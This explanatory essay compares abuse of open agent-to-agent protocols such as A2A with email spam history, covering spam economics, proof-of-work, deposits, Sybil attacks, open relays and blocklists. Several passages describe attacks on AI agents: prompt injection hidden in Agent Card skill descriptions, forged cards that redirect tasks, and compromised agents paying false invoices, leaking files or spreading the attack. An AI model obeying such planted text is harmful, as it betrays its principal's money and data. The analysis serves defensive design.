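# Abuse of open agent-to-agent protocols, judged by the history of email spam

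## How email and agent protocols carry messages between strangers

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, including sending messages, on behalf of a person or organisation (its principal). Some tasks involve agents from more than one company. A travel company's agent, for instance, may need an airline's agent to book a flight. Software companies have therefore begun to publish protocols, which are shared rules for the format and order of messages, so that agents with different makers and owners can communicate. Google released one such protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025, and any developer may build an agent that uses it.

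Email is the nearest precedent. It runs on an open federated protocol, a public set of rules that lets independently run servers exchange messages without a central operator's permission. Anyone with a server could write to anyone with an address, and spammers used this to send unwanted mail. Receivers first shared lists of senders to refuse, then adopted ways to verify where a message came from and began judging senders by their past behaviour. A few large providers now handle much of the world's mail. If agent protocols take the same course, the consequences may be more serious, because an agent can act on a hostile message without a person reading it. Some companies would also become gatekeepers, able to cut a sender off from many recipients by refusing its messages.

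### The path of an email

Suppose Alice writes to Bob, whose email address is at a different domain. Alice's mail program hands the message to her provider's server, which sends it to Bob's provider's server using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). SMTP dates from 1982, and *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008) sets out the version that came into general use.

Alice's server first finds Bob's by looking up the part of his address after the @ sign in the domain name system, the internet's distributed directory of names. *RFC 2821*, the version of the standard that Klensin's replaced, sets the order of the search. The server looks first for an MX record, in which a domain's owner names the machine that receives its mail. If the domain has no MX record but has an ordinary internet address, the server tries that address. A domain may list several mail servers, each with a preference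 number, and the sender tries the lowest number first. Bob's provider publishes these entries itself, so a newcomer needs only a domain and a machine to start receiving mail.

Alice's server connects to Bob's and gives its own name, a return address and Bob's address. It then sends the message, which contains a separate "From" line, the one Bob will see. Bob's server accepts the message and keeps it until he collects it.

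Under the original design, servers accepted nearly all of this information without checking it. A program on any connected machine could give a false server name and a false return address, and put a bank's name in the "From" line. Bob's server could check that Bob had a mailbox and see the numerical address of the machine connecting to it, but SMTP gave it no way to check the rest. Requiring the return address to match the "From" line would have blocked legitimate mail from mailing lists, which have good reasons to use two different addresses. Engineers later added checks on the sender's domain, called SPF, DKIM and DMARC, to a system that already worked without them.

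### The path of an A2A task

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, gives the example of a planning agent that needs a toll-free driving route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport. The planning agent delegates the job to a vendor's agent with which it has had no previous contact. In A2A, the planning agent is the client and the vendor's agent is the server.

The client starts from the vendor's domain name, much as Alice's server started from Bob's. It fetches the Agent Card from a fixed location on that domain. This is the public file in which an A2A agent states its name, skills, address and login requirements. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a sample card for such a route planner. The card names the company behind the agent, describes two skills (finding routes and making maps) with sample requests for each, and lists three network addresses in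 order of preference. It also specifies that clients must log in through Google. The client picks the first address whose message format it can use. A client may instead find cards through a catalogue, or its owner may enter them by hand. Reading a card at the fixed location normally requires no login. Ghumare points out that new clients could not discover an agent if they needed a credential to read its card.

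Next the client logs in. The card lists the kinds of credential that the server accepts, and the client obtains one outside A2A, then attaches it to every request. How clients obtain credentials largely determines who can connect. One operator might accept anyone with a Google account, while another using the same open protocol might accept only firms that have signed a contract.

The client can now send its message, which may contain text, files or structured data. The server returns either a direct reply or a task, which is a numbered record of the work and its current state. A task can end in completion, failure, cancellation or rejection, and it can also pause. In one of the specification's examples, a client requests a flight without naming any cities. The server marks the task as needing input and asks for the cities, and the client replies, under the same task number, that the trip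 is from San Francisco to New York. When the work is done, the server returns an artifact, A2A's word for a task's output, which would be the route in this example. For long jobs, the client can check back at intervals, hold a connection open for updates, or give the server an address to send them to. The server never exposes the vendor agent's tools, memory or underlying model to the client.

Both systems use domain names to find a recipient, and neither has a central office that approves new participants. They differ most plainly in login. Email servers routinely accepted mail from unknown machines, while Google's launch announcement, *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, by Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues (2025), listed support for business-grade login systems among A2A's design principles. Agents are also more exposed than mail servers, because an A2A server will often pass a client's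 words to a language model that can act on them, whereas Bob's mail server stores Alice's words for Bob to read. The client is exposed too, because its own model may read the card and the artifact, both of which a stranger wrote.

Some A2A traffic may pass between parties that already have a relationship. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025), a discussion draft for the body that publishes internet standards, describes two ways a travel company's agent might deal with an airline's agent. In one, the two companies already have a relationship and their agents use accounts set up for it. In the other, the traveller is the airline's customer and gives the travel company's agent permission to act. Shopping is closer to email, because a buyer's agent may well approach a merchant the buyer has never dealt with.

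### MCP, and who looks after the protocols

News coverage often pairs A2A with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which came from the AI company Anthropic. MCP connects an agent to tools and data, such as a database or a booking system, while A2A connects it to another agent. One job can use both. In the route example, the vendor's agent might take the request over A2A and look up current traffic over MCP, and the client would see only the finished route. Unsolicited contact like email spam is mainly a problem for A2A, because whoever runs the agent usually chooses which tools to connect over MCP, though text that comes back from a tool can still carry an attack.

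Google launched A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies. On 23 June the Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that houses open-source projects, announced that it had taken on the protocol, and in August IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A. Version 1.0, which Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes as the first stable version, followed in March 2026. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, as that foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) confirms. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains that this moved A2A from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to its specialist arm for agents. Anthropic had already donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation when it opened in December 2025.

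By August 2026 the foundation counted more than 150 supporting organisations. That figure measures endorsement, not how many messages pass between agents whose owners have no prior dealings. No single operator owns the protocol, just as no mail provider owns SMTP. Shared control of the specification determines who may change the rules, but each operator still decides whose messages to accept.

### Identity, permission and conduct

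Authentication is proof that a message comes from its stated sender. Authorisation is a decision about what that sender may do. Reputation is a judgement of a sender based on its past conduct, which a receiver uses to decide whether to accept its messages.

A2A's error rules distinguish authentication from authorisation. A server must reject a request without a valid credential if the server's Agent Card requires one, because the client has not been authenticated. It must also refuse a client that has a valid credential but tries to open somebody else's task, because the client is not authorised to do so. The specification leaves the rules of permission to each agent's operator and defines no reputation system. A company can therefore register a domain, prove that it owns the domain and send a million worthless requests, passing authentication every time. The same limit applies to the digital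 signature that an operator may put on an Agent Card. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) advises developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind it.

Four kinds of abuse matter for the comparison. The first is unwanted bulk requests, the agent counterpart of ordinary spam. They may cost an agent's owner more than spam costs a reader, because each request can trigger paid computation. The second is impersonation, or posing as another sender. In email, the impersonator forges the "From" line. For agents, Ghumare describes an attack in which a false card copies a trusted one but changes the address, so that the client sends its work to the attacker.

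In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities to gain influence or escape punishment. Examples include a spammer who moves to a new domain after each block and an agent operator who creates a hundred agents to praise one another. Authentication alone does little to stop this, since each false identity can have its own domain and credential. Prompt injection is text that an AI system reads as content but follows as an instruction. Ghumare gives the example of an Agent Card whose skill descriptions contain hidden instructions for the client's model. Fraudulent emails that persuade people to make payments are loosely similar, but a person at least has a chance to become suspicious. A properly identified sender can carry out an injection, and an honest sender can do so unknowingly by passing on poisoned text.

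### Four links in the comparison

The prediction that agents will repeat email's history depends on four claims: openness brings abuse, abuse brings identity checks, identity checks lead to reputation systems, and reputation systems favour large providers. Any of them can fail even if the earlier ones hold. If, for illustration, each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). Strong evidence that agents will attract spam would support only the first claim.

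An open messaging system attracts abuse when strangers can reach many recipients and earn more from sending messages than it costs them. Email met both conditions. An A2A operator who gives credentials only to business partners shuts strangers out and so has little reason to fear bulk messages from them, whatever the protocol allows.

Abuse may then lead to identity checks, depending on what else receivers can do about it. They might instead charge for each request or cap the number that any caller can make. Email's engineers added checks on the sender's domain after spam had appeared, whereas A2A supported logins from its first release, so A2A's identity checks are not evidence that agents have begun to repeat email's history.

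Reputation depends on identity checks because a record of conduct must be attached to a lasting name. If names are easy to replace, an abuser can drop one with a bad record and take another, and receivers learn mainly to distrust newcomers. Receivers must also be able to tell good conduct from bad. People recognise most spam on sight, but when an agent has followed a planted instruction, its principal may see no sign of it.

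Reputation favours large providers if judging senders well takes a lot of traffic, or if receivers treat unfamiliar senders as suspect. A provider with hundreds of millions of mailboxes is likely to encounter a new spammer sooner than a small server does. A public record that every receiver could consult might narrow that advantage. It is also uncertain how much spam contributed to email's concentration, since the big providers also offered free storage and spared companies from running a server. If convenience caused most of the concentration, email is weaker evidence of a link between spam and concentration than it looks.

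A few companies could also come to control agent traffic even without any spam. The Chinese phone maker Huawei has made A2A the standard connection between its built-in assistant and the agents inside apps on its operating system, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A company that owns the assistant is well placed to decide which agents reach its users.

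## The economics of sending unwanted messages

Whether openness brings abuse depends largely on whether bulk messaging pays. Suppose someone sends N messages, a share p of the recipients respond, each response is worth v to the sender, and each message costs c. The sender's profit is

N(pv − c)

If a message costs c to send and has a probability p of getting a response worth v, it brings in pv on average. Before fixed costs, sending is profitable when the response rate p exceeds c/v. Fixed costs, such as writing the software, are paid once, so they matter less as the number of messages grows. Above that response rate, every extra message adds profit, so the sender has a reason to send as many as possible.

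Postal advertising has the same formula with a much larger c. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) gives a rough cost of $250 to $1,000 per thousand items. At the lower figure, each letter costs 25 cents, so an advertiser who makes $50 on a sale needs one buyer in 200 to break even. Spam cost a little under $80 per million messages at retail prices, so a spammer with the same product needed only about one buyer in 625,000. The spammer therefore hardly needs to choose recipients, which the postal advertiser has to do with some care.

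### What one spam campaign earned

Spammers rarely disclose their finances, and the response rate was the hardest figure for outsiders to obtain. Kanich and colleagues obtained it by infiltrating Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers controlled remotely. Storm had three tiers. A few master servers issued instructions, proxy machines relayed them, and worker machines collected address lists and message templates and sent the spam. Any infected computer reachable from the internet could become a proxy, so the researchers infected eight of their own virtual machines and let workers connect to them.

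As instructions passed through these proxies, the researchers' software replaced the links in the spam with links to their own websites. The workers sent the same volume of spam as before, but anyone who clicked reached a near-exact copy of Storm's online pharmacy. The copy worked as far as the checkout button, which returned an error page, and the researchers never took payment details. They counted each attempt to check out as a sale, after excluding the automated visitors that security companies send to inspect such sites.

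Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the workers received orders for 347,590,389 pharmacy emails. Mail servers accepted roughly 82.7 million of them. These led to 10,522 visits and 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88 in all. The response rate was therefore about one in 12.4 million, and the revenue was

$2,731.88 ÷ 347.59 million messages ≈ $7.86 per million

A spammer who hired a botnet at the retail price would have lost more than $70 on every million messages. The real loss would have been larger, because online pharmacies typically paid whoever brought in the customer only about half of each sale. Storm kept sending the spam anyway, and Kanich and colleagues suggest that its operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid no retail price. They note that the campaign's addresses had almost the same mix of domains as the campaigns that spread Storm's own software, which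 only the operators had reason to run. The eight proxies handled about 1.5 per cent of the network. Scaling up from that share gives revenue of about $3.5 million a year for the whole campaign, before the pharmacy's share and other costs.

The revenue estimate is based on only 28 customers, and nobody knows whether their cards would have worked. The researchers warn strongly against using their rates in other settings. But ten times the revenue would only have roughly matched the retail price of sending, so the finding that this campaign depended on very cheap delivery can hold even if the estimate is far too low.

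The study also covered emails that posed as electronic postcards to trick people into installing Storm. The researchers substituted a harmless program, and 316 of about 84 million such messages led somebody to run it. That is one in 265,000, or about 47 times the rate of attempted purchases. A successful infection gave Storm's operators another computer from which to send spam, but no immediate payment, so v can consist of access as well as money.

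### The cost to everyone else

The formula N(pv − c) omits the recipient's time and what companies spend on filters. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue. In an earlier draft, Reiley and Rao (2012) calculated that the ratio for car theft was about a third as high.

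The ratio compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so including other countries' costs would raise it, as would using profit instead of revenue. The cost estimate is also conservative. Rao and Reiley note that other writers often cite $50 billion.

A gap this wide suggests that a very small charge might be enough to deter spam. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would have exceeded the revenue from Storm's pharmacy campaign, while a person who sent 60 emails a day would pay about 22 cents a year. It is hard to make spammers pay the charge themselves, but economists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to do it.

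### Postage paid in computing time

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that a sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message. They rejected ordinary postage because charging for notes between friends might lead people to use email too little. A suitable puzzle has to be moderately hard to solve and very easy to check, and solving a thousand must take about a thousand times as much work as solving one.

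One of their puzzles uses square roots in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a chosen prime. The sender's computer condenses the message, the time and the recipient's address into a single number, finds its square root, and attaches the answer. With a prime of 1,024 binary digits, this takes roughly a thousand multiplications by any known method. The recipient's computer checks the answer by squaring it, which takes one multiplication. Since the address is part of the puzzle, a spammer cannot reuse an answer for other recipients.

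Computing time is easily converted into a monetary cost. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor's *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* uses the example of a puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve for each message, which would limit a computer to 8,640 messages a day. If the computer cost a dollar a day to own and run, each message would cost about 0.012 cents, or $116 per million. That is nearly 15 times what Storm's pharmacy campaign earned per million messages.

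In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the proof-of-work puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost a dollar a day, and noted that spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per message. At a response rate of 0.003 per cent, which they took from newspaper reports, an advertiser could afford that price on any product with a profit above $33 per sale (0.1 cents divided by 0.003 per cent). Making spam unprofitable at that price meant limiting each computer to 2,000 messages a day, with a puzzle that took about 43 seconds to solve.

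Storm's response rate was about 370 times lower than 0.003 per cent, so this calculation probably overstates the difficulty needed, at least for campaigns like Storm's. Laurie and Clayton's other calculation does not depend on the response rate. It assumes that spammers steal computing time by infecting a million machines. To reduce spam to 1 per cent of the volume of legitimate mail, the puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes to solve, which would limit each infected machine to 250 messages a day.

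Laurie and Clayton checked both limits against records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Measured hour by hour, the looser limit would have obstructed 5 per cent of legitimate senders and the stricter one 13 per cent. An average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, but some of these customers sent far more, and many sent their day's mail in a short burst.

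These figures are a strong case against requiring a puzzle for every email, but they don't settle whether puzzles would work if required only on first contact. Dwork and Naor had already proposed that each user keep a list of frequent correspondents whose mail needed no puzzle. Adam Back, who invented a widely known puzzle scheme called hashcash, objected that the calculations ignored requiring puzzles only on first contact. In a mailing-list reply, *3. Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), Laurie conceded that this might well change the result, though it would bring many complications. Spammers could still use stolen machines to solve the puzzles.

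Legitimate bulk mail needs another exemption. In Dwork and Naor's design, a pricing authority holds a secret shortcut to the puzzle and, for a fee, uses it on approved mailings such as conference announcements. All users agree to obey this authority, which would control who could send bulk mail at a reasonable price.

### Deposits for a stranger's attention

Puzzles require the same work from a welcome stranger as from a spammer. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed a refundable charge. The recipient sets the amount, and a stranger must deposit it for a message to arrive. After reading the message, the recipient returns the money or keeps it.

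If recipients keep a deposit of size d with probability q, the sender's expected cost per message rises from c to c + qd. If one recipient in a thousand kept a one-cent deposit, the sender would pay an extra $10 per million messages, enough to wipe out the revenue of Storm's pharmacy campaign. A welcome sender, such as a long-lost friend, would normally get the cent back. The scheme relies on senders knowing what their messages contain before recipients do, so that people who expect to annoy their readers also expect to lose their deposits.

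Loder and colleagues compared deposits with an imaginary filter that never makes mistakes. Such a filter blocks every message that is worth less to the recipient than the effort of reading it, including some that would benefit the sender much more than they would burden the recipient. A deposit lets the sender compensate the recipient for reading these messages. Under some conditions in their model, deposits therefore leave people better off than the perfect filter does.

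Recipients also have a reason to set the price too high. In the simplest version of the model, where the value of messages is evenly spread and recipients keep every deposit, the recipient gains most by charging

½[(S − c) − (R − e)]

Here S is the most that contact is worth to any sender, R is what an average message is worth to the recipient, and e is the recipient's cost of reading it. The deposit that maximises the combined benefit to both sides is e − R, the recipient's average loss. Suppose sending is free, contact is worth between 0 and 20 cents to senders, and an average message is worth 1 cent to a recipient who spends 5 cents' worth of time reading it. The best deposit for both sides together is 4 cents, but the recipient would charge 12, and only 40 per cent of the messages would be sent. The combined benefit per potential message would then be 4.8 cents, compared with 6.4 cents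 under the 4-cent deposit and 6 cents with no deposit.

Loder and colleagues acknowledge that recipients may feign interest in a subject to attract deposits from people who write about it. Lim (2008) argued in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that hijacked computers might make the scheme unworkable, because a spammer who controls a stranger's machine may be able to spend the stranger's money too. An email specialist writing on the weblog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* predicted that the scheme would cost billions of dollars to build and would be "a non-stop source of fraud and scams". Someone would also have to hold the deposits and settle disputes, and if most people used the same few payment companies, those companies could refuse service to senders they disliked.

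### The price of a new name

Receivers can also make abuse expensive by blocking the names that abusers use, but only if a new name costs something. If a name costs k and its owner sends M messages before receivers block it, the name adds k/M to the cost of each message. The speed of detection therefore matters as much as the price of the name. A $10 domain adds $1,000 per million messages if receivers block it after 10,000 messages, but only $1 per million if they block it after 10 million. At Storm's rate of revenue, a spammer would have had to send about 1.3 million messages from a $10 name to recover its cost.

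Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) examines what happens when anyone can easily discard a name with a bad reputation. In their model, strangers meet repeatedly at random, and each chooses whether to cooperate. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they have built up a record. Cheats who change names have to go through this period again each time, while honest players go through it only once.

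Friedman and Resnick proved that, in their model, no stable arrangement can sustain significantly more cooperation than one that distrusts newcomers. The proof assumes a large population whose members eventually leave and occasionally make mistakes. It gives a reason to expect that an open network where new names are easy to get will treat strangers badly, even if nobody intends to exclude them. A company launching its first agent would then bear some of the harm from other people's abuse.

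Receivers could admit newcomers on better terms if they knew that each name belonged to a different party. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one party can always pass as many, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that Douceur calls extreme and unrealistic. For example, a network that asks a hundred names to solve a hard puzzle at the same moment can expose a single impostor behind them only if that impostor has no more computing power than an ordinary participant, and a botnet's operator has far more.

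According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, only trusted certification could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. The certifier must ensure that each party receives exactly one identity, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check that is expensive at scale. Somebody must also find and cancel stolen identities. This defence therefore gives a central body control over who can join.

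### When agents send and receive

Agents change each term in the sender's calculation, though not all in the same direction. The table gives the break-even response rate for several cases. The first two use the delivery costs from *Spamalytics*, and every other number is illustrative.

| Case | Cost per message | Value of a success | Successes needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted letter | 25 cents | $50 | 1 in 200 |
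| Copied spam email | 0.008 cents | $50 | 1 in 625,000 |
| Message drafted for one person | 0.1 cents | $50 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Message drafted for one agent that can spend money | 0.1 cents | $500 | 1 in 500,000 |
| The same, with a one-cent deposit that the recipient always keeps | 1.1 cents | $500 | 1 in 45,000 |

A language model can write a different message for every recipient, but each one takes computation, while copying a fixed text costs almost nothing. At a tenth of a cent per message, personalized drafting costs $1,000 per million messages, about 12 times the retail price of spam in 2008. That expense is worthwhile only if personalized messages persuade more recipients or bring in more money from each. Falling model prices would reduce the expense, and a sender can avoid it by copying one text to every agent, as spammers did with people.

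A single text may work better on agents than it did on people. Only about one in 7,900 of the pharmacy emails that mail servers accepted led to a visit, because filters caught most of the rest and people ignored others. An agent whose job is to answer requests may process every one that gets past its login. Many agents also run on the same few models, so an attacker can test a prompt injection privately and send only the version that works. Shared models also help defenders, because fixing one widely used model lowers p for every agent that runs on it. Experiments measure p directly, so they are a better guide than analogies with human readers.

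The value of a successful attack depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only looks up train times gives an attacker little to steal, while one with a payment card might pay a false invoice, and one with access to company files might send them to the attacker. Storm's postcards already exploited access in this way. An agent might also forward the attack, so that its principal pays to send the next round of messages. If each compromised agent contacted 200 others and one in a hundred of those were compromised, each success would produce two more, and the attack would grow at no further cost to its author.

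Agents also change what unwanted messages cost the recipient. Suppose an agent's owner pays 2 cents for the computation to handle each request. A million worthless requests would cost the owner $20,000, while a sender who could deliver them at the 2008 price of spam would pay $80. A business rival might pay that just to impose the cost, even if no agent ever responded. Because owners see the bill, they have a more direct reason than email users had to run cheap checks before calling an expensive model, to cap requests, or to charge for them.

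Puzzles and volume limits look less promising for agents than they did for email. Laurie and Clayton found that too many honest people sent mail in bursts, and a shopping agent that compares prices may contact hundreds of merchants within minutes. Deposits may suit agents better, since software can quote a price and settle a fraction of a cent without asking its principal. Lim's objection still applies, because an attacker who takes over an agent might spend its principal's money on deposits. How hard or expensive it is to get a new name will vary from one A2A operator to another, depending on which credentials each accepts. Where agents rate one another, how hard or expensive it is to post a false rating also matters.

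### What incentives cannot predict

The break-even formula shows when sending pays, but p and v must be measured. Laurie and Clayton used the best response rates they could find in 2004. Four years later, a pharmacy campaign sent by Storm, a large botnet, had a response rate hundreds of times lower. Anyone estimating the profits of agent spam today has even less data. The formula also treats p as fixed, though a sender eventually runs out of new recipients. Storm's 347.6 million pharmacy emails went to only 213.8 million different addresses.

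Some unwanted messages have no profit motive. Laurie and Clayton excluded from their British data five customers whose machines a spammer or virus was exploiting, and another 145 whose faulty settings made email loop continuously. Two agents could also keep answering each other by mistake, and a charge per message would stop them only if somebody noticed the bill or the money ran out.

Senders' incentives are not enough to predict which defences receivers will adopt. Making senders solve computational puzzles or pay deposits works best when nearly every receiver requires it, and the first mail provider to do so would lose messages from people whose software could not comply. Email operators began by refusing mail from known spammers, which a provider can do without waiting for anyone else to change.

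## How email closed its open relays and built blocklists

The earliest known email advertisement went out in May 1978 on the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the internet. Gary Thuerk, who marketed computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), wanted to fill two product presentations in California, and a colleague typed in the West Coast addresses from the network's printed directory. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* reproduces the message. The mail program accepted only 320 addresses and the rest ended up in the body of the message, so DEC sent the advertisement again to people who had missed it.

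The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the Arpanet, complained to Thuerk's boss and told users that the network was for official government business only. Templeton thinks this reaction probably kept spam away for many years. The agency still depended on the institutions that ran the machines to enforce its rule, and the public internet had no such agency.

### Relaying as a courtesy

An open relay is a mail server that forwards mail from anyone to anyone. Until the late 1990s most mail servers worked this way, and their administrators saw this as helping their peers. Lopp's *The Death of Decentralized Email*, a critical history by a former email engineer, explains that servers passed one another's mail along because connections were slow and unreliable. Open relays also let people send mail when their own server had broken down, according to *The return of the open relays* (2013) by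 Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers. They helped travelling users too, because before mail programs could log in to send, a server had no simple way to recognise its own users on an unfamiliar network. Some administrators found the workarounds for this so annoying that they left their relays open, according to Spam Resource's *Salesforce Marketing Cloud* (2025).

Bernstein's *Internet host SMTP server survey* (1996) tried half a million network addresses, got a greeting from 26,070, and estimated that the internet had more than 660,000 mail servers. Bernstein wrote that almost all of them allowed uncontrolled relaying. The survey identified each server's software but reported no relay tests, so Bernstein probably inferred this from how the common programs behaved.

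SMTP lets a sender transmit one message with many recipients, and the relay delivers a copy to each. A spammer who gave a relay a 10-kilobyte message for 10,000 people at different domains would upload less than a megabyte, and the relay would send out about 100 megabytes. The relay's owner therefore bore most of the cost of sending, the c in the spammer's profit formula.

An American company called Cyber Promotions began spamming on a massive scale around 1997, at first from its own servers. When administrators blocked its addresses, it switched to other companies' relays. It sent many thousands of messages through each one, often leaving the owner with no capacity for its own mail. This made it harder for receivers to decide whether to block, because blocking a relay also blocked its owner's legitimate mail.

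### Closing the relays

Lindberg (1999), in *Anti-Spam Recommendations for SMTP MTAs*, set out a rule for refusing to relay. The server checks the recipient's address and the network address of the connecting machine. It ignores the caller's stated name and return address, since both are easy to forge. If the recipient belongs to a domain that the server handles, it accepts the message. Otherwise, it forwards the message only if it recognises the connecting machine as authorised. Bob's server would still accept a stranger's mail for Bob and send Bob's own mail anywhere, but it would no longer carry a stranger's mail to Carol at another company.

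This rule still let strangers write to anyone if they delivered the mail themselves. Lindberg hoped that spammers would then have to work from their own machines, where receivers could block them and courts could act against them. He also warned that if 99 per cent of servers closed their relays, spammers would find the other 1 per cent or connect directly to each recipient's server.

The Internet Mail Consortium, a trade association, measured how quickly servers closed in five rounds of tests, each on 500 servers drawn at random from those that handled mail for its mailing-list subscribers (Hoffman, 2002, *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*). In January 1998, 51.8 per cent delivered a stranger's test message to a third party. The share fell to 17.6 per cent in July 1999 and 6.4 per cent in January 2001, and in August 2002 only two of the 500 servers delivered the message. The security firm NTA Monitor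 found a similar drop among British companies' servers, from 91 per cent in 1997 to 1 per cent, according to LinuxSecurity's *Open relay spam is dying out*.

Yet Spamhaus reports that the number of active open relays grew through 2001 and levelled off at between 200,000 and 250,000 in 2002. Both accounts can be true, because subscribers to an email trade group's lists probably had better-run servers than most people, and Hoffman tested only machines that received mail for a named domain. A neglected server that received no such mail could relay spam without appearing in his sample.

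Closing most open relays was not enough to reduce spam. The amount of spam people received rose while the relays in Hoffman's sample closed. Hoffman concluded that spam was unrelated to the number of open relays, but that goes too far. The few hundred thousand relays still open in 2002 were plenty for spammers, and nobody knows how much spam there would have been if the rest had stayed open.

### A blocklist query, step by step

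In 1997 two engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, started a list of network addresses that had sent them spam. Levine (2010) recounts in *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* that they first distributed it as a feed for routers, but many network managers were not ready to use the feed. They then published the list through the domain name system, which mail servers already consulted for every delivery. It became the Real-time Blackhole List of the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), and others copied the method.

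Suppose a machine at the network address 192.0.2.99 connects to Bob's mail server, and Bob's provider uses a blocklist published under the name `bad.example.com`. Bob's server reverses the four numbers, adds the list's name, and looks up the result, `99.2.0.192.bad.example.com`, as it would an ordinary domain name. If the list's operator has created an entry there, the reply is usually 127.0.0.2, which means the address is listed, and Bob's server refuses the connection. A second entry can state the reason, which Bob's server can pass back to the sender. If there is no entry, the server tries the next list or accepts the connection. Some servers treat a listing as one factor in a score instead of refusing outright.

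The lookup uses few resources and can take place before Bob's server has received any of the message. Blocklists also put pressure on the owners of open relays. Soon after a spam run began, automated lists added the relay it was using, and receivers started to reject the owner's legitimate mail too. The owner then had to fix the server and ask for it to be removed from the list. On a mailing list for the NetBSD operating system, Rupprecht (2000) replied to an administrator who had just heard from ORBS, a list of open relays, that a "shiny new" server was an open relay. Software makers were changing their default settings over the same years, so nobody can say how many relays were closed because of blocklists.

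### Disputes over who belonged on a list

Some list operators tested other people's servers without asking. After somebody scanned for relays by brute force in 1998, Candreva suggested in *RelayFinder* (1998) testing only servers that had connected to an internet provider, then telling their owners how to fix them. Operators never agreed on whether such testing was acceptable. Lewis and Sergeant opposed any automatic test without a specific reason for suspicion in *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (2012).

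The tests could also be wrong. *SMTP erroneous open relay tests* criticizes some testers for counting a server as an open relay as soon as it accepted a test message, because certain mail programs accept such messages and never deliver them. Hoffman's results suggest that acceptance was a fair guide at first but a poor one later. In January 1998, 288 of the 500 servers accepted the test message and 259 delivered it. By August 2002, 16 accepted it and only two delivered it, so a tester who relied on acceptance would have wrongly counted 14 servers as open relays.

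Some operators listed a whole range of addresses because a few machines in it had sent spam, so neighbouring machines were listed too. Lopp describes a split between those who wanted to spare bystanders and those who thought the extra pressure useful. It was sometimes hard to tell who was a bystander. In 1999 an administrator protested that a list had wrongly included one of his servers. Haug (1999) answered that the server was probably relaying for others, and named four open relays on the same network.

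Getting off a list could be difficult too. Lewis and Sergeant say that operators should answer removal requests within two days and must do so within seven. They condemn charging for removal, which they compare to a protection racket, and report that some operators listed people who had insulted them. Several operators who wanted to close down listed every address on the internet, so any server still using the list might reject all its mail. The owner of one list, in CircleID's *When DNSBLs Go Bad* (2015), describes the same step as a last resort against misconfigured servers that kept querying the wrong name. Levine points out that anyone who uses a blocklist gives its operator partial control of their server. Senders who had never chosen the list also bore these risks, and small servers were less likely than large ones to get a mistake noticed.

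Some of those senders sued. MAPS faced at least three lawsuits in 2000, according to Lopp, after publishing a page titled "How to Sue Us". The best-documented case involved Spamhaus, a British non-profit that had listed e360 Insight, a marketing company in Illinois. Spamhaus began a defence but withdrew it, so e360 won by default. The court awarded e360 $11,715,000 based on a sworn statement by its owner. Leyden's *Court junks $11m judgment against Spamhaus* reports that the court also barred Spamhaus from listing the company. In 2007 an appeals court threw out the award and the ban but left the default in place. After a trial over the damages, the lower court awarded $27,002, which the appeals court cut to $3 in Judge Hamilton's *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project* (2011).

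e360 won by default, so the courts never decided whether it belonged on the list, and the case is a weak guide to what a blocklist may lawfully publish. Hamilton observed that Spamhaus did not block email itself and that internet providers chose to act on its list. A rejected sender could therefore find that the list's operator had only expressed an opinion, which thousands of receivers had each followed.

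### From relays to home computers

As relays closed, spammers moved to open proxies, which forward internet traffic for strangers, and to home and office machines they had infected with viruses. Spamhaus dates this shift to 2003. By 2005 or 2006 open relays no longer mattered much. Infected machines could connect straight to each recipient's server, as Lindberg had warned. The owners of those machines paid for the electricity and the connection, so spammers avoided the higher costs Lindberg had expected.

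Blocklists worked less well against hundreds of thousands of home connections, many of which changed address daily. Receivers responded by listing the entire address ranges that internet providers assign to homes, reasoning that home machines should not deliver mail directly. Some also used greylisting, in which a server temporarily refuses mail from an unfamiliar sender, because a proper mail server will try again and spam software usually won't.

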